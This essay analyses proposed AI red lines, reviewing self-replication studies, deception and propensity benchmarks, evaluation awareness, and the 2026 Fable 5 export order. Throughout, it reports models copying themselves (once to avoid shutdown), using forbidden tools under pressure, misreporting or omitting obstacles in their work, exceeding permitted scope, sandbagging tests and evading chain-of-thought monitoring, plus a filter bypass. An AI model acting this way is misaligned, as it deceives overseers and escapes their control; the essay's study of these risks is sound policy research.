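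The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, endorses no particular red line, but its organisers say a treaty could, for example, ban developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They list this as a limit on AI behaviour, but they define behaviour as what systems can do, so the ban would also be triggered by capability.

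Copying software harms nobody in itself. Self-replication is a proxy for loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, treats self-replication in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as an ability that could help a system evade human control. A developer can switch off a system that runs only on its own servers, but once copies are running elsewhere, somebody has to find and disable every one. In the expected-harm formula, replication could therefore raise N, the number of attempts, while P and h would still depend on what else the copies could do.

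### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems could replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Both have published weights, so a copy can run without the developer's servers. The researchers connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told it to replicate itself and did not intervene further. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program running its own model after identifying a possible technical conflict.

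Pan and colleagues stressed that OpenAI and Google had given their own, stronger models the lowest risk rating for replication. They also showed that a system could copy itself before being shut down, but the system had not formed that plan itself. The researchers had added code that ordered it to copy itself when the shutdown signal arrived.

Many readers were unimpressed by *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. A LessWrong commenter described the task as copying a working installation to another folder on the same computer. That description fits the published success rates, which come from a single isolated machine, although the researchers had first made the copying work between two networked computers. In a 2024 forum thread with the same title as the paper, Will Howard pointed out that the systems had ready-made scripts for starting a copy, and another commenter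 called the exercise "just another programming task". A later post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, also noted statistical gaps. Llama's five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

Another LessWrong commenter raised a problem that a harder test would not fix. Packing an AI model into an ordinary computer virus would produce a self-replicating AI, even if the model did nothing to help the virus spread. The commenter concluded that replication alone can't be the red line, and that the system would also have to spread better than a virus, do more damage once it arrived, or tend to build its own means of spreading with less human help.

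Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the finding more seriously. He wrote that it showed systems could put themselves out of human reach, but that there was not yet major evidence that they had "the volition to do this" (Clark, 2025).

The Fudan team answered some of the criticism with a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., March 2025), which tested 32 systems. Each had to log in to a service to obtain a separate virtual machine, find out which software was missing and start a copy there. The researchers supplied the login details, so the systems still did not have to get past anyone's defences. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, including a Qwen model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, which succeeded three times.

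Models that scored higher on a broad benchmark of general ability also copied themselves more successfully (the correlation was 0.69), and none below a certain score succeeded. A ban on the ability to copy would therefore have come close to a ban on competent models with published weights. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B already had millions of users among software developers. A year after the first Fudan paper, AISI reported no evidence of any model attempting to replicate spontaneously.

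### Testing the steps separately

AISI's own test, RepliBench (2025), divides replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

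AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. A real attempt would also require completing every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

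The result also depends on how attempts are scored. By another measure of the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model can meet that standard with a success rate of only about 7 percent on single attempts. One success in ten might reasonably show that an ability exists, but a regulator who wants to know how fast copies would spread needs the rate for single attempts.

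In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies linked to loss of control. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because they read the second Fudan study as evidence that AI systems could replicate and AISI's RepliBench as evidence that systems fell short, and the two cancelled out under their scoring rules. Both results could be right, because Fudan gave systems access to the target machine, while AISI also tested whether they could obtain one. A regulator would have banned 11 systems using the Fudan test but might have banned none using RepliBench.

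Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February of that year, reported similar findings on the abilities relevant to loss of control. Researchers had seen rudimentary versions of these abilities in laboratories, where the systems typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published a stronger result in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a system had to break into a computer before it could set up a copy there. The researchers counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests.

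| Model | What it copied | Refused | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
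| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them copy a Qwen model instead. The Beijing line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the highest success rate, but its copying fell outside that wording, while the much weaker Qwen models crossed the Beijing line. If anyone stole or published Claude's weights, Claude could probably use the same skill to copy itself.

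The refusals are some evidence of propensity. GPT-5.4 declined more than half the time, which cut its overall success rate from 33 to 15 percent. Air and colleagues doubt that refusals offer much protection, because they were inconsistent and anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training.

Copies also made further copies. Given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent at the second stage and 6 percent at the third. Differences between the targets account for some of that drop.

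Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the break-in easy. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection, and the AI systems knew where to find the weakness. On real machines, the necessary passwords are seldom within reach. A copy also needs a server with powerful graphics processors, and few servers on the internet have them. The researchers think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to spreading outside a laboratory, but they did not test this step.

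While these scores were rising, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped treating replication as a trigger. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the capabilities that required stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint, which did not require them, and in 2026 it removed replication from its thresholds entirely. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. Both companies had a commercial interest in fewer triggers, but the weak connection between copying and harm is also a legitimate reason for the change.

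### How copies would multiply

Whether copies spread depends on two rates. Suppose that each running copy makes b successful copies a day and that people shut down a fraction d of the running copies each day. If N_0 copies are running at the start, the number after t days is

N(t) = N_0 × e^((b − d)t)

The number of copies grows only if b, the rate at which each copy makes new ones per day, is greater than d, the rate at which copies are shut down per day. It then doubles every 0.693 / (b − d) days. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.06, the number doubles about every 17 days, and 100 copies become about 3,700 in 90 days. If the systems are equally good at copying themselves but people shut copies down twice as fast, so that d = 0.12, the number halves about every 35 days and 100 copies fall to about 17 in 90 days.

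Chance matters when there are only a few copies. Under the same assumptions, if b is greater than d, the descendants of a single copy eventually die out with probability d / b. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.06, that is 60 percent. If ten copies escaped, the chance that the descendants of all ten would eventually die out is about 0.6 percent.

The laboratory tests measure part of b. In the Palisade study, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. A system that found a new target every hour and succeeded a third of the time would have a b of 8, and the number of copies would double about every two hours. Outside the laboratory, b depends mostly on how often a copy finds a powerful, poorly defended machine, and nobody has measured that.

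The tests also do not measure d. AISI's tasks include keeping access to a machine, but only in a simplified setting, which cannot show how quickly real owners would notice an intruder and remove it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If companies detected copies at a constant rate and shut each one down on detection, d would be about 0.07 per day. If one in three attempts succeeded, each copy would then need to find a suitable target about every five days for the number of copies to grow. The 10-day figure may not apply to copies that occupy expensive processors, since an owner might notice the lost computing power sooner. But Air and colleagues point out that moving large models between servers is routine in AI work, which could hide the copying.

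Renting the processor that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would need $24,000 to $48,000 a day. RepliBench checks whether a model can buy computing, but neither it nor the second Fudan study shows systems supporting themselves over time. Copies that break into machines avoid the rent, but they have fewer machines to target, and the owners want to remove them.

Finally, a system has to try to replicate. The Fudan and Palisade researchers told their systems to do so, except in a few extra trials at Fudan. In one of those, a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate while under pressure to keep a service running. These results show that some circumstances can lead a system to copy itself, but not how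 often those circumstances arise in ordinary use. Escaping a test environment also doesn't necessarily involve replication. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from one without copying its weights.

If an AI has no motive to spread, a criminal can instruct it to. Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of a self-spreading AI as a separate danger from an AI that spreads on its own initiative. Deliberate release requires less of the system, whose own inclinations then matter only if it refuses.

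### Computer worms

Computer worms show that replication can cause serious damage without any intelligence. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, usually through a flaw in common software. Most do limited damage, but a few, including WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, caused losses commonly estimated in the billions of dollars, above the billion-dollar threshold in the legal definition of catastrophe.

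A worm can have a high b because it can run on almost any computer with the right flaw, whereas a copy of a large AI model needs a powerful server. The damage a worm does depends largely on how many machines share the flaw, how quickly their owners repair it and what the program does after it arrives. A test of whether an AI system can copy itself measures none of these. Worms are also part of the baseline for marginal risk, since anyone who wants self-spreading software can already get it.

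Howard suggested two reasons why worms have not become a major threat to humanity, though he admitted he had made them up. Worms are fragile, because repairing the flaw they exploit stops them, and they cannot gain new abilities as they spread. He thought the Fudan systems made no real progress on either problem. The Palisade result weakens the first reason. Qwen3.6-27B found and used a different weakness on each of the three machines it entered, so repairing one flaw would not have protected the other machines. The targets were easy, but an AI that could do the same against defended machines would keep its b high when an ordinary worm's b fell to zero. That ability to adapt comes from skill at breaking into computers, which a trigger could test for directly.

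### Whether a ban would cost little

Supporters of the red line can argue that if b exceeded d even briefly, people might never find every copy. Since such a mistake could not be corrected, it would be better to prohibit the ability before anyone used it. They can add that hardly anyone has a lawful need for software that copies itself without permission, so a ban that also covered some harmless systems would have little downside.

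The second claim holds for the act of copying without permission but is much weaker for the ability to copy. Companies that run internet services routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises and shut them down when it falls. An AI agent that manages such a service may have to copy AI systems, including its own, as part of its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a replication test based on this work, in which agents must keep an AI service running as demand changes. A newer scenario adds an automated process that keeps shutting the service down to free resources. The researchers worry about agents that ignore resource limits, disregard instructions not to spread, or hide their copies. An agent that stayed within its limits would need the same technical skills.

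In the Palisade study, the copying part of the task involved moving files, installing software and starting a service, which is routine work for server administrators. An agent that can do this for a customer can do it with its own files if it has access to them. The Beijing statement refers to human assistance as well as approval, so on a strict reading the line could apply to an agent that carried out an approved deployment unaided. The line also covers systems that create new AI systems of similar ability, so it could apply to agents that help to build AI models.

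A prohibition on the act would allow these uses, but it would take effect only after copying had begun, which is too late if the copying cannot be undone. It could also fail to cover a criminal who deliberately releases a self-spreading AI, because a human has authorised every copy. Lawmakers could cover this case by requiring permission from the owner of the target computer. The capability wording does cover the criminal's tool, because a system able to spread without permission keeps that ability even when someone authorises the copying.

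A narrower trigger might cover only systems that can break into computers and install themselves there without help. This would exclude agents that merely manage servers but include models that security teams use to find weaknesses before criminals do. It would also have come too late for the Qwen models in the Palisade study, whose weights were already public. Nobody can recall every downloaded copy of a published model, so the trigger works only if the developer tests the model before releasing it.

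*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes prohibiting unregistered copies of AI agents, but not the ability to self-replicate. Agents copy too quickly for anyone to approve each case, so the organisation deploying an agent would decide in advance what copying to allow. Every copy would have to register immediately, and the organisation could also be liable for unregistered copies. A rogue system or a criminal would not register, so the proposal allows for a rule that registered agents report any unregistered agent they meet. If that rule worked, it would raise d, but only on networks where registered agents were present.

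## Deception: what models can do and what they tend to do

The replication tests distinguished between AI systems, since some copied themselves and others did not, but capable language models hardly differ in whether they can deceive.

Here, a system deceives when its output leads someone to a false belief that serves the goal set by its task or training. The system need not be conscious or mean harm. Deceiving the people who test and supervise AI matters most, because a system that misled them could cross other limits unnoticed. The experts who met in Beijing in 2024 gave this its own red line, which rules out systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other lines. Unlike the line on replication, it concerns what a system does rather than what it can do.

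### An ability that nearly every model has

A language model explaining a tax rule to a newcomer has to choose words that fit what the newcomer already believes and lead to the right conclusion. It can use the same skill to mislead. Novelists rely on this skill when they ask a model for a liar's dialogue, as do companies that ask for fake messages to teach staff to recognise fraud. A developer who trained the skill away would probably also make the model worse at teaching and answering questions.

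Models sometimes deceive the people they work for. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which models had identified the safe or correct action and still lied when lying served their objective.

In the invented example, where 5 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, a test for the ability to deceive would flag practically all 1,000. It would miss none of the dangerous ones, but only 0.5 percent of the flagged systems would be dangerous, the same share as among all 1,000.

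What separates the 5 from the rest is mostly propensity. When the system itself makes the attempt, the number of attempts, N in the expected-harm formula, equals the number of opportunities it meets, O, multiplied by the share of them that it takes, q:

E[H] = O × q × P × h

Here q is the propensity. Suppose two models each carry out a million tasks a year in which misleading the user would make unfinished work look finished. They are equally convincing, so P and h are the same for both, and a capability test would give them the same result. If one model tries to mislead the user in 1 percent of these tasks and the other in 0.01 percent, the first makes 10,000 attempts a year and the second makes 100.

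### Putting a tendency on a scale

Researchers usually measure propensity by putting a model in a set of situations and counting how often it does the unwanted thing. The resulting rate depends on which situations they choose. Suppose a model misreports its work in 1 percent of routine tasks and in 40 percent of tasks with an impossible deadline. If one test task in ten has such a deadline, the overall rate is 4.9 percent, and if half of them do, it is 20.5 percent. A legal limit of 10 percent would allow the model under the first test and ban it under the second.

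Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a measure that separates a model's tendency from the demands of each situation. They start from a standard formula for ability. If θ (theta) is the ability of whoever takes a test and b is the difficulty of a question, the chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability grows, and a sets how steeply. More ability never hurts. With tendencies, too little and too much can both spoil a decision. The researchers therefore give each task a band of suitable levels, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, and multiply two curves:

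P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Now θ is the model's position on a scale for one tendency, from about −3 to 3. The left-hand curve falls towards 0 when the model has too little of the tendency, and the right-hand curve does when it has too much. Two adjustments make the result easier to read. If r is half the width of the band, setting a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the curves steeper for narrow bands, and setting A = 1 / σ(a′r)² raises the peak to exactly 1. A model in the middle of the band then always succeeds, and a model at either limit succeeds about half the time.

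One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is best because it pays $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. The band for this question runs from −3 to 1 on the scale for risk aversion. A model below the band would gamble on the $500, and a model above it would take the certain $10.

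With a set to 1, a′ is about 1.65 and A is about 1.08. GPT-4o, whose measured risk aversion was −1.34, would then choose the best option about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for Llama 3.2, at −2.79, and about 49 percent for a small DeepSeek model, at 1.10. Llama 3.2 would fail because its risk aversion is too low and the DeepSeek model because its risk aversion is too high, a difference that a simple success rate would not show.

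To find θ, the researchers gave each model about 250 easy questions on each tendency and calculated which value made its answers most probable. They also instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other, at seven levels. For most models and tendencies, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured value was at least 0.9. Because the same model can behave quite differently under different instructions, a rule about propensity would have to specify the instructions under which it applies.

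Knowing a model's tendencies only slightly improved predictions of which questions it would answer correctly. The researchers trained a program to make these predictions, first from the abilities each question demanded and then with the tendencies added. They scored it by how often it ranked a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding a model's tendency to answer beyond its knowledge raised the average score by just under 0.02. Across six existing question sets, adding tendencies helped by a similar amount when the program had not seen the set, and made no detectable difference otherwise. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more when models work as agents on long tasks, but they did not test this.

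None of the four tendencies they measured is deception. The closest is answering beyond one's knowledge, since a model that bluffs misleads people. The formula could fit candour too. A model negotiating for a client should keep the client's highest price secret but should not lie about it, so its band would have both a lower and an upper limit. When the model reports its own work to supervisors, it can hardly be too candid, so the upper limit drops out and the formula reduces to the ordinary one-sided curve.

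*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed in October 2026 with a larger set of tests. It contains 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and conformity. Deception is not among them, so the battery does not give regulators a standard test for a tendency to deceive. The closest propensity it covers is Machiavellianism. One AI model wrote the items and labelled each with the range of propensity levels at which the right answer should appeal. Another model then rated the items without seeing the labels. The two agreed exactly on 30.5 percent of the items and to within one level at both ends of the range on 83.2 percent. This comparison checks the quality of the questions and does not measure any AI system.

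### Agents that may break a rule

A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act. Sehwag and colleagues tested models as agents with simulated tools in cybersecurity, biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-proliferation. In each of their 979 scenarios, the agent can complete a task with either of two tools, one safe and one that uses a dangerous capability. The agent's instructions forbid using the second tool and describe the damage it would do.

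The safe tool never works. Every correct call returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of growing urgency, from increasingly senior people. The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tests:

- a shrinking deadline
- financial losses for the organisation
- threats to the agent's own continued operation
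- offers of more authority
- dwindling resources
- signs that nobody is checking

A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at least once. Under pressure, the average was 46.9 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 79.0 percent, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest, below the 15.8 percent of the smaller o4-mini. Without pressure, o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2 percent of scenarios, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model with published weights, did so in 57.8 percent.

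When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, although the descriptions and warnings stayed the same. When asked directly, the models called the forbidden tools unsafe more than 99 percent of the time, so nearly all of them would have passed a test of safety knowledge.

Sehwag and colleagues describe general ability as "largely decoupled" from propensity. They report a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in safety between models. If the result holds more widely, a ban on the most capable models would select models almost at random with respect to this tendency.

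The scores exaggerate how often models would misbehave in ordinary work. The forbidden tool was the only way to finish, and an agent could resist for more than a hundred turns and still count as a failure if it gave in once. An average score of 46.9 percent would mean about a 5 percent chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages (one without pressure and 12 with it) if the chance were constant, but many models gave in as soon as the pressure began. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the models with the highest and lowest scores, were among those that helped write and check the scenarios, although 54 human reviewers examined the results. The benchmark also covers kinds of rule-breaking other than deceiving a supervisor.

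### What inability can still offer

Ability still affects harm when it correlates only weakly with propensity, because the formula multiplies the two. Suppose one model breaks the rules at half its opportunities but succeeds in only one attempt in a thousand, while another breaks them at 2 percent of its opportunities and succeeds half the time. The first causes harm at 0.05 percent of its opportunities and the second at 1 percent, 20 times as often. Sehwag and colleagues deliberately removed such differences in ability by using a forbidden tool that took no skill to use.

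A model's inability to cause a harm is also a stronger assurance than a low propensity to cause it. A low propensity holds only in circumstances like those tested, and further training can change it. A system that cannot break into a computer will not do so whatever deadline or instructions it is given, and whatever its tools are called.

Nobody can offer that assurance for deception in general, since the ability to deceive comes with fluent language. The ability to evade the monitoring that would expose deception is narrower, and might serve as a trigger instead. Developers monitor models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra,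 was better still at evading this monitoring in some tests, according to passages of OpenAI's report on it quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Models vary in their ability to evade monitoring, and a system needs something like this ability to mislead its supervisors for long. Few users have a lawful need for it, so a trigger based on it would block fewer lawful uses than a trigger based on deception in general. The ability may still grow as a by-product of general skill, in which case the trigger would catch the best models. A model could also mislead people without evading monitoring if nobody reads its reasoning.

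### Models that recognise a test

Propensity tests can understate deception because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misleads people in 4 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 2 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls to 0.4 percent, and the developer can report a fivefold improvement even though the model still misleads users in 4 percent of real tasks.

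OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that mentions of being tested became far more common in a model's reasoning during one experimental training run. Later figures have both risen and fallen. Forkast reported that Apollo found such mentions in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them and written less about it. The counts cover only what a model writes, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

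Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to a real target. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI gave this caveat about its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model attacked simulated targets outside its authorised scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By contrast, OpenAI had found about half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol in its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. Both results could be accurate, because the tests used different situations and AISI's ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

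Capability tests share part of this problem, because a model can deliberately underperform. The blogger thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in some biology tests, where its scores slipped while one outside evaluator saw large gains. A high score is still solid evidence of a capability, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, but a low score may be deliberate. In propensity tests, bad conduct in a realistic scenario should be taken seriously, but good conduct is weaker evidence the better the model is at recognising tests.

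### The release that OpenAI shelved

A propensity result stopped a model release in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

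The same model had become better at complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but that it sometimes used outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which an agent with too little persistence gives up and one with too much oversteps its instructions.

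A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would have had trouble singling out GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had already released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, with extra safeguards, although it met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack ability, the higher of its two danger levels. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The remedy also left the underlying abilities in place. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

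OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after a seven-week delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and had cut off their internet access. The new model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and is the first OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

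GPT-6.2 Astra's conduct is harder to judge. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI does not give the size of this increase in those passages. The behaviour resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Because models increasingly recognise the tests, thezvi takes the similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

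Jain had said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a "bar" for staying within scope and communicating honestly about its work. OpenAI set that bar, ran the tests and decided seven weeks later that another model had cleared it, while it was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Shelving a finished product is costly, so the September decision is good evidence that the company took the results seriously. It is weaker evidence that the company would do the same if a rival were about to overtake it.

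## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it wanted to keep on the market, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed one model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, which both defenders and attackers do. Nobody had publicly reported any harm. By contrast, OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra three months later.

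### Release, recall and return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

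A week earlier, the Trump administration had issued an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic knew somebody could bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the bypass. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at Anthropic said that officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.

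Both models were still available when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

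On 26 June Lutnick let trusted partners on a list use Mythos 5 again, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It did not cover Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional filter.

### A licence requirement for one company

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to other countries. US law can also treat giving such information to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the order applied inside Anthropic's offices. Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without writing a rule for the whole industry.

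*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

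The lawyers consider the department's use of these powers novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Its published advice since 2009 had been that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export, and customers of Fable 5 only send requests to a server and get answers. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

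Neither legal ground defines how capable a model must be to need a licence. However, one official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is a capability trigger, but nobody outside the government could apply it because officials had not published a test for reaching that level. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish technical criteria under an existing category of export rules, so that developers would know which models need a licence.

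Officials became less confident in the safeguards between 9 June and 12 June, though the models' abilities did not change. They issued the order in response to a very capable model combined with a way to bypass its filters, and most of the argument that followed was about how much the bypass let people do.

### What the Amazon report established

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute and could not sell either model while the order lasted. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the flaws as minor and previously known. Anthropic also said nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had led to a harmful result.

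Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced what Fable 5 had done.

Anthropic's comparison with other available models measures marginal risk. If an attacker can get the same result from a model already on sale, the bypass adds little danger. But Anthropic gives no success rates, and a weaker model that needs fifty attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that needs two. The result also depends on using the models available in June 2026 as the baseline. The same abilities would look like a large gain over the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline for biology.

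Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws.

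However, a demonstration shows only the minimum that a bypass makes possible. If the Amazon researchers tested theirs on easy flaws, weaker models would match the results even if the same technique also worked for serious attacks. The National Security Agency reviewed the problem and believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Officials also maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials offered no public evidence for either claim.

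Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos and that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The outcome gives its position some support. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter for the reported technique, which would have been a poor remedy if officials still thought that users could remove the safeguards altogether. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and more joint testing, and those promises may have mattered as much as the filter.

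### The case for acting first

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says he did cite a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The regulation he relied on requires such a risk. But The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* says Bloomberg reporters who also saw the letter found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

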